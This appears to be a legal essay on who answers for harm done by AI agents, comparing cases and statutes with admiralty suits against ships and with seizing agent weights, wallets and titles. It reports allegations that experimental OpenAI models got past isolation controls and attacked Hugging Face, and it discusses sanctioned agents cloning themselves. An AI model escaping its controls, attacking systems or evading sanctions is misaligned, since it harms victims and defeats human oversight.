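A search engine in Germany normally has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation, because it lists other people's statements. The Munich court held that the AI summaries were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. The order required no proof of fault. The court also noted that a victim might otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims. Because the publishers had complained, the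 court did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only with a complaint.

SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that Google had argued the disputed text no longer appeared. The court thought the danger of repetition remained because nobody can fully see how the model produces such text, so similar text could return at any time. An order against the company therefore covers future outputs that repeat the claim, which shutting down one instance would not prevent.

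The decision is an interim injunction, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend, because courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different statutes. But SKW Schwarz also describes a Berlin ruling of 1 June 2026 in Google's favour. A perfume maker complained that AI summaries mentioned its trademarks alongside cheaper imitations. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks for its own products, partly because each statement matched a linked search result. The case was about trademarks, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling. In all these disputes over AI summaries, Google was both developer and deployer, so the judges did not have to choose between the two.

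California's lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns a company running its own model. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than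 80 times during testing.

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, rather than on product liability or vicarious liability. Both claims concern how OpenAI ran its tests, so the state does not have to prove which of the 700 agents did what. The number of agents could still affect the penalty, which is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Each defendant would owe $2,500 if a court treated the whole attack as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted one violation per agent. The complaint also alleges misleading statements to the public, which a court could count as separate violations.

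### What legislatures have done

California has also barred one defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

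The section creates no new claim, so the victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. A firm whose agent paid a forged invoice can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have expected such a payment. The two arguments are close to the same, and a court that applies the section will have to distinguish them.

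Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things. In Kentucky, James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill with a similar rule. According to Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, the bill also aims to stop people from escaping responsibility for a crime because they used AI to commit it.

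These laws prevent a deployer from passing its liability to a penniless software "person". They do not provide anyone to sue when an agent has no deployer. They also do not clearly prevent a claim against the agent as a thing, since a court can order the sale of a house without treating the house as a person.

The European Commission tried to make negligence claims easier as well. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product directive gives claimants similar help with evidence, but only for product claims. A business that loses money because another company's agent made a mistake still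 depends on national contract and negligence law.

In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That policy works only if existing law makes the creators liable, and several experts doubt that it does. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent broke in without being told to. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable".

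The doubt is strongest for criminal law. Negligence requires no intent, so a company that releases a dangerous agent without proper controls may still have to pay damages. But if the company took every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim fails too. Two proposals in Congress respond to this by targeting the developer, whatever the deployer did. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable for not reasonably restricting its models' hacking capabilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make even a careful developer pay for the harm.

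### When the victim cannot say which agent did it

A victim normally has to prove which defendant caused the harm. Courts have relaxed this requirement in two well-known kinds of case, and lawyers might try to extend both exceptions to AI agents.

In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The guns and ammunition were alike, so Summers could not prove who had fired it. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and since neither could, both were liable for the full loss. This rule, called alternative liability, depends on every defendant having been careless, and normally on the victim having sued everyone who could have caused the injury.

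The rule would work for a small group of careless deployers. For example, two firms might each leave an agent running without limits on the same open-weight model. Both agents probe a hospital's network on the same night, and one crashes it. The hospital can tell from its logs which model was involved, but not which firm was running it. Each firm is then in the position of one of the hunters, and a court could make it prove that its agent did not cause the crash.

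The argument for alternative liability weakens quickly as the number of firms grows. If 2,000 firms run the same model with due care and one unidentified instance causes a loss, 1,999 of them did not cause it. Alternative liability gives no reason to hold any of these careful firms liable.

In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court refused to apply *Summers*, because the actual maker might not be among the companies she had sued. It held instead that, if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each would pay damages in proportion to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question.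 If the damages are $1 million and the defendants held 50, 30 and 10% of the market, they pay $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000, and on the usual reading the victim does not recover the remaining $100,000. Other American states have divided over this rule of market-share liability.

Market-share liability is usually unnecessary when the instances are identical. All 10,000 instances in the common-model case come from one developer, so a victim with a product claim knows whom to sue even if nobody can tell which instance caused the harm. Market-share liability might be useful if several companies sold access to unmodified copies of one defective open-weight model and the victim could not tell which company had served the copy. But someone would have to decide how to measure each company's share. DES pills followed the same formula, so a company that sold twice as many created about twice the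 risk. Counting instances of an AI agent would not measure risk in the same way, because instances that only write birthday cards add nothing to the risk that a hospital's network will crash.

A swarm differs from both cases. The eighteen Claude instances in the home-network story all worked for one householder. If that householder is legally responsible for them, it doesn't matter which one approved the connection. The OpenAI-based service and the Qwen agents had other roles, and their makers' market shares can't be used to work out who caused the loss. If several agents each took a necessary step, each careless person behind them helped to cause the whole loss, and many legal systems let the victim collect all of it from any one of those people. In the innocent version of the story, however, perhaps nobody was careless, and relaxing the proof of causation doesn't help a victim who can't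 prove fault.

### Forks and ownerless agents

Current law has a rule for forks. Under the new European directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Because this test depends on a change's effect rather than its size, training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, the experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, could be a substantial modification even though it took little computing. California's section 1714.46 likewise applies to people who "modified" an AI system.

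But the rule helps only if the victim can find the person who made the fork. A stranger who downloads public weights, removes the safeguards and runs the result from another country may be anonymous or have no money. The victim will then turn to the original developer, who will reply that the model did not have the defect when it was released. The developer may also be exempt, since the directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the product's defects. Courts will have to decide whether giving away a model's weights to attract paying customers counts as a commercial activity.

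The Munich court's reasoning is also hard to apply to open weights. The court attributed the AI's statements to Google because nobody else could influence the system. The developer of a published model has no such control over the copies. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence in releasing the weights, but would have to show that a careful developer would have kept them private or protected them better.

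If an agent has no owner, a victim may have no deployer to sue. If the owner is known but dead, the victim can usually claim against the estate, at least for a limited time. If the owner is unknown, American courts often let a claimant start a case against an unnamed defendant, as California's complaint does by naming "DOES 1-100" alongside OpenAI. But the claimant must identify the real defendant before collecting anything. The developer is liable only if the product was defective or the developer was careless, and an agent that pays its own bills may be working as the developer intended.

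### The case for keeping the default and the case against it

Herbosch thinks lawyers exaggerate how much AI disrupts liability law. Unpredictable products, uncertain causes and defendants with better information than the victim all existed before AI, and courts learned to deal with them. On this view, AI agents are largely like other products. The real differences are that some systems are unusually complex and opaque, and that many of their benefits go to people other than those who pay for them. These differences justify adjusting existing rules, as Herbosch does for training data, but not creating a new kind of defendant.

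Gervais and Nay add that the law has never required a mind for conduct to be attributed. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes, and they hold people to deals their agents made, even deals those people neither foresaw nor wanted. Gervais and Nay therefore separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to a human or company without making the agent a legal person.

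The recent cases support this view where a solvent company ran the system. Air Canada had to pay, and Google received a court order. California could sue OpenAI without any theory of what an AI agent is. In each case the claimant knew which company to sue, and that company could, at least allegedly, have prevented the harm.

Critics such as Weil, and Arbel and colleagues, are concerned with cases where one of these conditions fails. Strict liability for developers would remove the need to prove carelessness, so it would help a victim when everyone had been careful. It would cover a stranger's fork only if the original developer were also liable for the stranger's retraining, and that liability would make publishing weights much riskier. It would not help the victim of an ownerless agent whose developer is unknown or bankrupt. Even if that agent has money, a private claimant usually has to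 name and sue an owner before a court will order payment.

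## How a ship can be sued: liability in rem

Admiralty law, the law of ships and sea trade, has long let claimants sue a ship itself, in an action in rem, without naming its owner. It does so because a ship can do great damage and then leave for another country, and its owner may be hard to find or sue.

### One claim from collision to sale

On 13 November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* apparently lost its steering on the Mississippi at New Orleans and hit a docked river cruise ship, which rolled onto its side. *New Orleans port sues to get control of tanker* (Collins, 2026) reports that everyone survived and that the port sued within hours, claiming at least $1 million for damage to its terminal. A subsidiary of a Chinese company owns the tanker, so if the tanker had left, the port might have had to pursue the owner's assets abroad.

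The port's claim against the ship rests on a maritime lien, a right to be paid out of a particular ship. The lien arises at the moment of collision, without a contract, a court order or an entry in a register. Somebody, usually a member of the crew, must still have been at fault in running the ship, so liability is not strict. The tanker's lawyers are already contesting fault, saying that the vessel was in "good order" and that the steering failure was "sudden and without warning", according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* (2026).

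To enforce the lien, the claimant asks a court to arrest the ship. In the United States, the claimant files a sworn complaint, and a judge issues a warrant if the conditions for a claim in rem appear to exist. A federal marshal then takes control of the ship, which must be within the court's district. A judge issued the warrant for the *Atlantic Asphalt* on the day of the accident. Eleven days later, claimants had filed 13 lawsuits, and a court had held another hearing and ordered the tanker to stay in New Orleans.

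Most arrests end when the owner or its insurer provides security, such as a bond, and the ship sails. *Costly legal battle to play out after incident in New Orleans port* (Revell, 2026) reports that the arrest order for the tanker lasts until its insurers post a bond. If the parties can't agree on the amount, American rules cap the bond at twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is smaller. A claimant owed $1 million by a ship worth $10 million could demand at most $2 million. The claimant's lien moves from the ship to the bond, so the ship leaves free of that claim. Practical Law The Journal's *Maritime Attachment* says that arrest also forces the defendant, in practice, to respond to the lawsuit. An idle ship earns nothing, and its owner still has to pay the crew and the bank.

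If nobody posts a bond, the ship can be sold. In the United States, anyone who claims to own an arrested ship normally has 14 days to tell the court, and the person suing must publish a notice so that unknown owners and other creditors can come forward. If nobody defends the ship, the court can give judgment by default. The marshal then auctions the ship, and the court confirms the sale. A judge can order the auction earlier if the ship is deteriorating or costs too much to guard.

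Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025) explains that a shipowner's bankruptcy reorganisation in the United States generally stops the arrest and sale of its ships. It adds that courts in at least one US jurisdiction have let a sale go ahead for some kinds of lien if the claimant sued before the reorganisation case began.

The sale price rarely covers every debt, so the court ranks the creditors. The table shows a simplified American ranking for an imaginary ship that sells for $10 million.

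| Claim, in order of payment | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of the arrest and sale | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Crew's wages | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Collision damage | $6 million | $6 million |
| Bank's mortgage | $8 million | $3 million |

If the collision had caused $18 million of damage, its victims would have shared the $9 million left after costs and wages, receiving 50 cents for each dollar owed, and the bank would have received nothing. Because claims from later accidents can be paid before the bank's, banks normally require a borrower to insure the ship.

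### Why a lien survives a private sale but not a court sale

In *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), a steamer collided with a barque in the Humber estuary, and the steamer's owners sold it to a buyer who knew nothing of the claim. The Privy Council held that the lien stayed with the steamer, so the buyer could lose the ship over a collision that happened before the sale.

This is hard on the buyer, who cannot look the lien up in a register. But if a sale ended the lien, an owner could defeat any victim's claim by selling the ship to a friend before it next entered port. Unlike collision victims, buyers can also protect themselves by asking about past accidents, making the seller promise that the ship has no debts, holding back part of the price, or buying insurance.

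When a court sells a ship under American law, every claim against the ship passes to the proceeds with the same ranking as before, and the buyer takes the ship free of all of them. The court publishes notice beforehand, and its judgment binds everyone with an interest in the ship, including people who never appeared in court. If old liens survived the sale, bidders would offer less to allow for unknown debts, and the creditors as a group would recover less.

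English law gives this strong kind of lien only for a short list of claims, including collision damage, salvage and crew's wages. Many other creditors, such as a company that sold the ship its fuel, can also arrest the ship, but their right begins only when they start a claim, so a genuine sale before then defeats it. American law, by contrast, gives fuel suppliers a maritime lien. A legislature that wanted claims to follow a thing to a new owner could likewise choose which claims do, and might include only those of people who never chose to deal with the original owner.

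A lien can also expire. In *Petroleos Mexicanos v. MT King A*, a federal appeals court considered a claim for damaged cargo, which American law requires the claimant to bring within a year. The court held that the lien expired once the year had passed, and that the court then no longer had the power to have the ship arrested.

### Whether the ship itself is the wrongdoer

Lawyers have explained the action in rem in two ways. According to the personification theory, the ship itself is the wrongdoer and owes the debt. According to the procedural theory, arresting the ship is a way to bring the owner to court and secure property to pay the claim. The theories lead to different results when the owner has done nothing wrong.

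Chief Justice John Marshall gave an early American statement of the personification theory in *The Little Charles* (1818), a case about a schooner accused of breaking a trade embargo. Marshall accepted that lifeless matter cannot commit an offence, but reasoned that the crew sets a ship in motion and the master directs the crew, so the ship acts through its master. The owner's innocence therefore did not save the schooner from forfeiture.

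In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the captain of an armed brig attacked other ships on a voyage from New York to the Pacific coast of Mexico. The owners had neither ordered the attacks nor known of them. The Supreme Court still let the government take the brig, but it returned the owners' cargo. Justice Joseph Story thought that seizing the ship might be the only adequate way to suppress such attacks. His reason was deterrence, which did not require the ship to be guilty. Both cases involved forfeiture to the government under a statute, rather than compensation for a private victim.

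Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, traced the theory's history in *The Common Law* (1881). He imagined a collision caused entirely by a leased ship. The tenant has put its own captain in charge, so the owner controls nothing and employs nobody on board. The owner is not personally liable, yet the victim has a lien on the ship. Holmes recognised the practical case for seizing a foreigner's ship instead of sending victims to foreign courts, but he believed the rule came from an older habit of taking revenge on the object that did the harm, as in the English deodand.

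The Supreme Court had already applied the rule in a similar case, *The China* (1868). A steamship leaving New York hit and sank a brig through the fault of a pilot whom state law had required the steamship to take. The Court held the steamship liable in rem. In 1901 the Court held that a shipowner is not personally liable for the fault of a compulsory pilot. Under these two rulings, a victim can take the ship even when a claim against its owner would fail.

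English law has adopted the procedural theory. The Indian government won a small sum in an Indian court for munitions missing from a ship's cargo. It then brought a much larger claim in rem in London for the rest of the cargo, which a fire had damaged. An English statute forbids a second claim on the same grounds between the same parties. The Indian government argued that the parties were different because it had sued the shipowner in India and was suing the ship in England. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1997), the House of Lords held that the real defendant was the owner in both cases and stopped the London claim.

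The procedural theory has trouble explaining why the lien in *The Bold Buccleugh* still bound the ship after it was sold to a buyer who was not at fault and owed the barque's owners nothing personally. Its supporters can answer that the lien is a property right, like a mortgage. A house buyer may lose the house to the seller's bank if the seller's mortgage is still in force, but the law does not treat the house as the borrower.

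American law still treats the ship as the defendant in form, and in *Petroleos Mexicanos* the appeals court described the owner as merely acting on the ship's behalf. But in *Continental Grain Co v The Barge FBL-585* (1960), the Supreme Court noted that critics had called the personification theory archaic and irrational. It let a judge transfer the claims against a barge and its owner together to another court, treating them in practice as one dispute.

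The choice of theory also affects how much a claimant can recover. An owner who appears in an English court to defend its ship becomes personally liable, so the claimant can pursue the owner's other assets if the ship doesn't sell for enough to cover the claim. In the United States, an owner can appear solely to defend the ship and then risks only the ship or the bond that replaced it.

### When a changed ship is still the same ship

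A lien that follows a ship through changes of name, flag and owner is useful only if courts can recognise the ship later. Since 1996 an international convention has required most large seagoing ships to have an identification number, which stays with the hull until the ship is scrapped. Owners who want to avoid attention often rename their ships. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers* (2026) describes a tanker that remained identifiable as one ship under three names, *Bella 1*, *Marinera* and *Era*. It reached Bangladesh as *Era* while its Russian owner was challenging an American forfeiture sale.

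Rebuilding is a harder case, and American courts have generally decided whether a ship is still the same one by looking at its hull. A ship remains the same through even extensive repairs and alterations if a substantial part of the old hull stays in place and the shipyard builds on it. If the yard breaks up the ship and uses its timbers or plates in another vessel, that vessel is a new ship. Replacing the engine or crew therefore doesn't make a ship a new one, even if the change removes the cause of the accident and makes the ship much safer.

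The hull test works because a hull is in one place at a time. An owner who sells a ship no longer has it, and lengthening a hull does not leave the shorter original behind. No court has had to decide which of two identical hulls was in a collision after someone copied the ship and the lien on it.

### Sister ships, one-ship companies and foreign flags

The ship that did the damage may sink or never return to a convenient port. Under a 1952 treaty, the Arrest Convention, a claimant can instead arrest another ship owned by the person who owned the first ship when the claim arose. Lawyers call this second vessel a sister ship, even if its design is different. A claimant can generally arrest only one ship for each claim.

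Sister-ship arrest fits the procedural theory much better than the personification theory. The sister ship was not involved in the events behind the claim, so the only reason to seize it is that it belongs to the owner who owes the debt. The claimants in *The Indian Grace* served their claim on a sister ship, the *Indian Endurance*. The maritime lien does not extend to a sister ship, and someone who buys the sister ship before the claim starts takes it free of that claim.

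The United States has not joined the 1952 convention, and its procedure for enforcing maritime liens can be used only against the ship subject to the lien. Practical Law The Journal contrasts that procedure with maritime attachment, which can be used against the defendant's property. A claimant can attach a sister ship if the owner is personally liable and cannot be found in the court's district. Attachment would not help the victim in Holmes's example, because the owner of the leased ship is not personally liable.

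Shipowners can avoid sister-ship arrest by putting each ship in a separate company. Suppose a family controls ten ships through ten companies, and one ship causes $30 million of damage but is worth only $8 million. The other nine ships belong to different legal persons, so none counts as a sister ship. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), the English Court of Appeal refused to treat ships as having the same owner merely because the same people controlled the separate companies that owned them. South Africa's Admiralty Jurisdiction Regulation Act of 1983 goes further than English law by allowing the arrest of an "associated ship", which includes one belonging to another company under the same control. The claimant still has to prove who controls both companies.

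Many owners also register their ships under flags of convenience, the flags of countries with which they have little connection, such as Panama or Liberia. Registering there can mean lower taxes and, depending on the country, less public information about who really owns the ship. A court can still seize a foreign-flagged merchant ship in local waters without knowing who is behind the company that owns it. But when that company owns only the one ship, a claimant who cannot find the people behind it is unlikely to collect more than the ship sells for, so a claim against the owner adds almost nothing to the in rem claim.

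### The owner's right to limit liability

Even an identified and solvent owner may not have to pay in full. The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 lets a shipowner cap its liability at the value of its interest in the ship plus the freight charges due for the voyage. The owner asks a federal court for the cap, and the court can gather the claims into one proceeding and divide the capped amount among the claimants. The cap applies only if the loss happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", as a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court quotes the Act. An owner who knowingly sent out a ship with faulty steering should lose the cap.

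American courts value the ship after the accident, so the worst accidents can leave the least money for claims. When the *Titanic* sank, its owner sought to limit liability in New York to about $92,000, mainly the value of the surviving lifeboats and the fares and freight for the voyage. Congress later set a minimum fund for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships of $420 per ton of the ship's tonnage. Britain follows an international convention that bases the cap on the ship's tonnage instead of its value. An owner there loses the cap only by causing the loss intentionally, or recklessly while knowing that such a loss would probably result.

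On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. Six days later its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability. They sought a cap of about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026).

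They have since paid or agreed to pay far more than the proposed cap. In October 2024 they settled with the federal government for $101,980,000, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. That was nearly all of the $103,078,056 the government had claimed and more than twice the cap. In May 2026 they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the cap. They also settled with the dead workers' families for undisclosed amounts, according to Simpson (2026), *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse*. They did not admit wrongdoing in any of the settlements.

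These settlements came before any ruling on whether the cap applied. The judge postponed the civil trial indefinitely in June, after a series of late deals (Kunzelman, 2026, *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*). Federal prosecutors had charged two Synergy companies in May with offences including misconduct causing death and failing to report a hazardous condition. The companies may have settled above the cap because they doubted it would apply, but the agreements don't establish that. Maryland chose its figure after examining the companies' resources and insurance limits, so the insurance behind the *Dali* mattered much more to the state than the ship's value did.

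Special procedures for suing ships do not widen the kinds of loss that the law compensates. In the Dali litigation, the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the 54 original claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. On 25 August 2026 the judge dismissed most of what was left, relying on *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927), which generally bars a negligence claim for lost income when the damaged property belonged to somebody else. Dockworkers who lost shifts and businesses that lost customers therefore cannot recover. The surviving claims include the city's for a damaged water main and four for damaged cargo (Simpson 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*).

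### An action in rem without a legal person

Writers who want AI agents themselves to be liable for harm often cite ships as a precedent. Leibo and colleagues, for example, say maritime law personifies the vessel so that there is always a defendant to sanction, and suggest courts could "arrest" an ownerless agent's software in the same way. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that this misreads the action in rem.

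In their view, a ship is neither an artificial person, which the law creates, nor a natural one, which the law only recognises. They compare it with the defendant casks in *United States v 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), which nobody thought had done wrong or had rights. Naming the casks as defendant gave the court authority to decide who should have them, even if their owner was absent or unknown. On this account, an action in rem is always about the rights of persons, and it binds everyone with an interest in the thing, not only those who come to court.

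*The China* is the hardest case for this argument, because the victim could take the ship even though the owner was not personally liable. Arrest therefore did more than give the court power over an absent debtor's property, since the owner owed nothing. But the ruling does not require the ship to be a person. The law can make a thing security for the harm done with it, whether or not its owner was at fault, without giving the thing rights or duties. The owner can then lose the ship, just as a parent who mortgages a house to guarantee a child's business loan can lose the house without having borrowed anything.

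If Alexander and colleagues are right, the law on suing ships is not a precedent for treating an AI agent as a wrongdoer or for expecting a penalty to change the agent's choices. Seizing a ship puts pressure on people who want it back. That pressure disappears if the owner is dead and nobody else wants the ship, although the court can still sell it.

The practical parts of the analogy still apply to AI agents. A court can seize something valuable without first finding its owner, invite everyone with a claim to come forward, rank the claims, and sell it with clean title. An ownerless agent's wallet may be the closest equivalent to the ship, if a court can get control of it, because the agent can't spend money the court has moved. Seizing a copy of the agent's software is less like arresting a ship, since other copies may still be running.

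## Seizing software that exists in many copies

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that courts treat an ownerless AI agent much as maritime law treats a ship. A person harmed by the agent could win a judgment against the agent itself, and the court could seize the money the agent operates with or "arrest" its software.

A simpler rule would forbid any agent to operate unless a human or company is responsible for it. Leibo and colleagues expect this rule to fail often, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies and decentralised networks. They also expect some ownerless agents to be useful. For instance, people might trust an agent to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it after its owner dies. The agent could later become harmful because it or the world around it changed.

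Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that arresting software has a weakness, because a sanctioned agent can clone itself and obtain new credentials. The owners of an indebted business do something similar when they close it and open a "phoenix company" that does the same work without the debts. Humans find it harder to take on a new identity because their bodies and social relationships are slow and difficult to change. Leibo and colleagues call this obstacle "identity friction" and argue that institutions have to recreate it for AI agents.

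Leibo and colleagues propose making registration a condition of doing business, so that a court could seize an agent's registered title, meaning its right to operate in the economy. A clone would have the same code but no title. The title would be worth having because providers of large models would check an agent's credentials and a list of sanctioned agents before serving it. Other agents would have to refuse to deal with a listed agent or risk sanctions themselves. Leibo and colleagues compare the result to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender.

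### What a court could take

A ship is a single object that a marshal can guard and a buyer can use, and its owner can't run it in two places at once. No single part of an AI agent has all these properties. The table compares the parts that a court might treat as the res, the thing that an in rem claim is brought against. Leibo and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the answers in the table are inferences from how agents run.

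| Thing seized | Can a court hold it exclusively? | Can a sale pay the victim? | Does seizure stop the harm? | Does a copy escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Yes, if the developer gives up every copy | Yes, perhaps many times over | Yes, but it also stops every other user | Only if somebody leaked one earlier |
| Published weights | No | No, because anyone can download them free | No | Yes |
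| Running instance | Yes, once officers stop it | Rarely | Until somebody starts another | Yes |
| Rented computing account | Yes, through the cloud company | Only from unused credit | Until the agent finds another provider | Yes |
| Wallet | Yes, once the court has moved the money | Yes, up to the balance | Only if the agent can't get more money | The software does, but the money doesn't |
| Registered title | Yes, through the registrar | Only if a buyer can use it | Only where others refuse to deal with unregistered agents | Yes, if it can register afresh or do without a title |

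An operator with a backup of an agent's files can restart the agent the same day, so seizing one copy gives the operator much less reason to post a bond or come to court than seizing a ship gives its owner.

Secret weights are an exception. In the common-model case, suppose the cheated client could have the developer's weights arrested on every server that stores them. All 10,000 instances would stop, and the developer would quickly post a bond. The client could then collect from the bond even if the developer had been careful, just as the victims in *The China* could take a ship whose owner was not personally liable. But in the meantime, 1,999 firms would have lost their invoicing agents because of a mistake at another firm. A statute that made developers strictly liable could give the client the same money without stopping anybody's work.

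Officers can preserve evidence by saving a running instance's memory and instructions before they switch it off. Stopping an instance rarely raises money, because although a competitor might pay for the saved memory, much of it is likely to be other people's confidential data, which a court could not simply auction. In the swarm case, the subagents had stopped running before anyone could seize them.

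A rented server belongs to the cloud company and may be serving other customers, so a court would have more reason to freeze the agent's account than to seize the machine. A court could more easily sell hardware that the operator owns. A single high-end AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the sale might cover a modest claim, though it would not affect a fork on somebody else's machine.

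### Code that nobody can own

In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court had to decide whether software beyond anyone's control is property. Tornado Cash mixes many people's cryptocurrency to make payments hard for outsiders to trace. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers). More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's power to change or delete some of these contracts. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had laundered money through it, and six users sued.

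The court ruled for the users. The sanctions statutes let the government block property, and the court held that property must be something that can be owned. Nobody could own the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could exclude anyone else from using them. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the court found the same requirement in the Treasury's own broader definition of property. The sanctions had not stopped the code, and the court observed that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

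The Tornado Cash case interpreted two sanctions statutes and did not concern AI. By analogy, its reasoning would matter most for an agent on a decentralised network where nobody can switch it off. Published weights are different because somebody controls each machine that runs a copy. The law firm BCLP's note *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the court's reasoning would not apply where an organisation keeps some control over its software. That reasoning would probably not protect an ownerless agent on an ordinary rented server, since the cloud company can cut it off.

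### Taking the money from a wallet

Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins in it. The key is as easy to copy as any other file, but copying it doesn't copy the coins. Once somebody moves them to a new address, no copy of the old key can spend them.

American authorities have seized cryptocurrency both with a key and with the holder's cooperation. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, paid hackers a ransom of 75 bitcoin. The FBI obtained the private key to an address that held most of the ransom and, with a judge's warrant, took 63.7 bitcoin, then worth about $2.3 million. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen from Silk Road, an online drug market, surrendered about 69,370 bitcoin, and the government brought a forfeiture suit against the coins. The issuers of some currencies, such as the dollar-backed coin USDC, can also block an address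 without anybody's key.

The Silk Road suit also involved a kind of copying. Bitcoin's blockchain had split since the theft, and people who held bitcoin at a split received an equal number of coins in a new currency. The government named three of the new currencies, Bitcoin Gold, Bitcoin SV and Bitcoin Cash, as defendants alongside the bitcoin, so the forfeiture did not depend on whether a claim to the original coins carries over to the new ones.

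Suppose an agent whose owner has died causes a $1 million loss and has $40,000 in its wallet. The agent signs its own payments, so its software must have access to the wallet's key or some means of using it. If the key is on a rented server, a court could order the cloud company to copy the server's contents and hand them over. The order would have to stay secret until the company complied, because the agent could move the money in seconds. The court could then publish a notice, as it would for an arrested ship, and hear claims from the owner's heirs and creditors without having to decide whether software can own money. If nobody else had a claim, the victim would recover 4% of the loss. The agent might stop for lack of funds, but a copy with its own wallet would keep working.

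Existing forfeiture law does not let private victims use this procedure. The government brought both cryptocurrency cases, and each was based on a crime. Forfeited money goes first to the government, which may then pass it on to victims. A victim of an ownerless agent would need a prosecutor's help or a new statute that created a lien on the agent's money.

### Registered titles and the domain-name cases

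American courts have a procedure for seizing an entry in a register. A 1999 statute, the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, lets a trademark owner sue a domain name in rem, but only if the owner can't find the registrant or can't bring the registrant before an American court. The company that keeps the register can transfer a name without the holder's consent, and nobody can keep a working copy.

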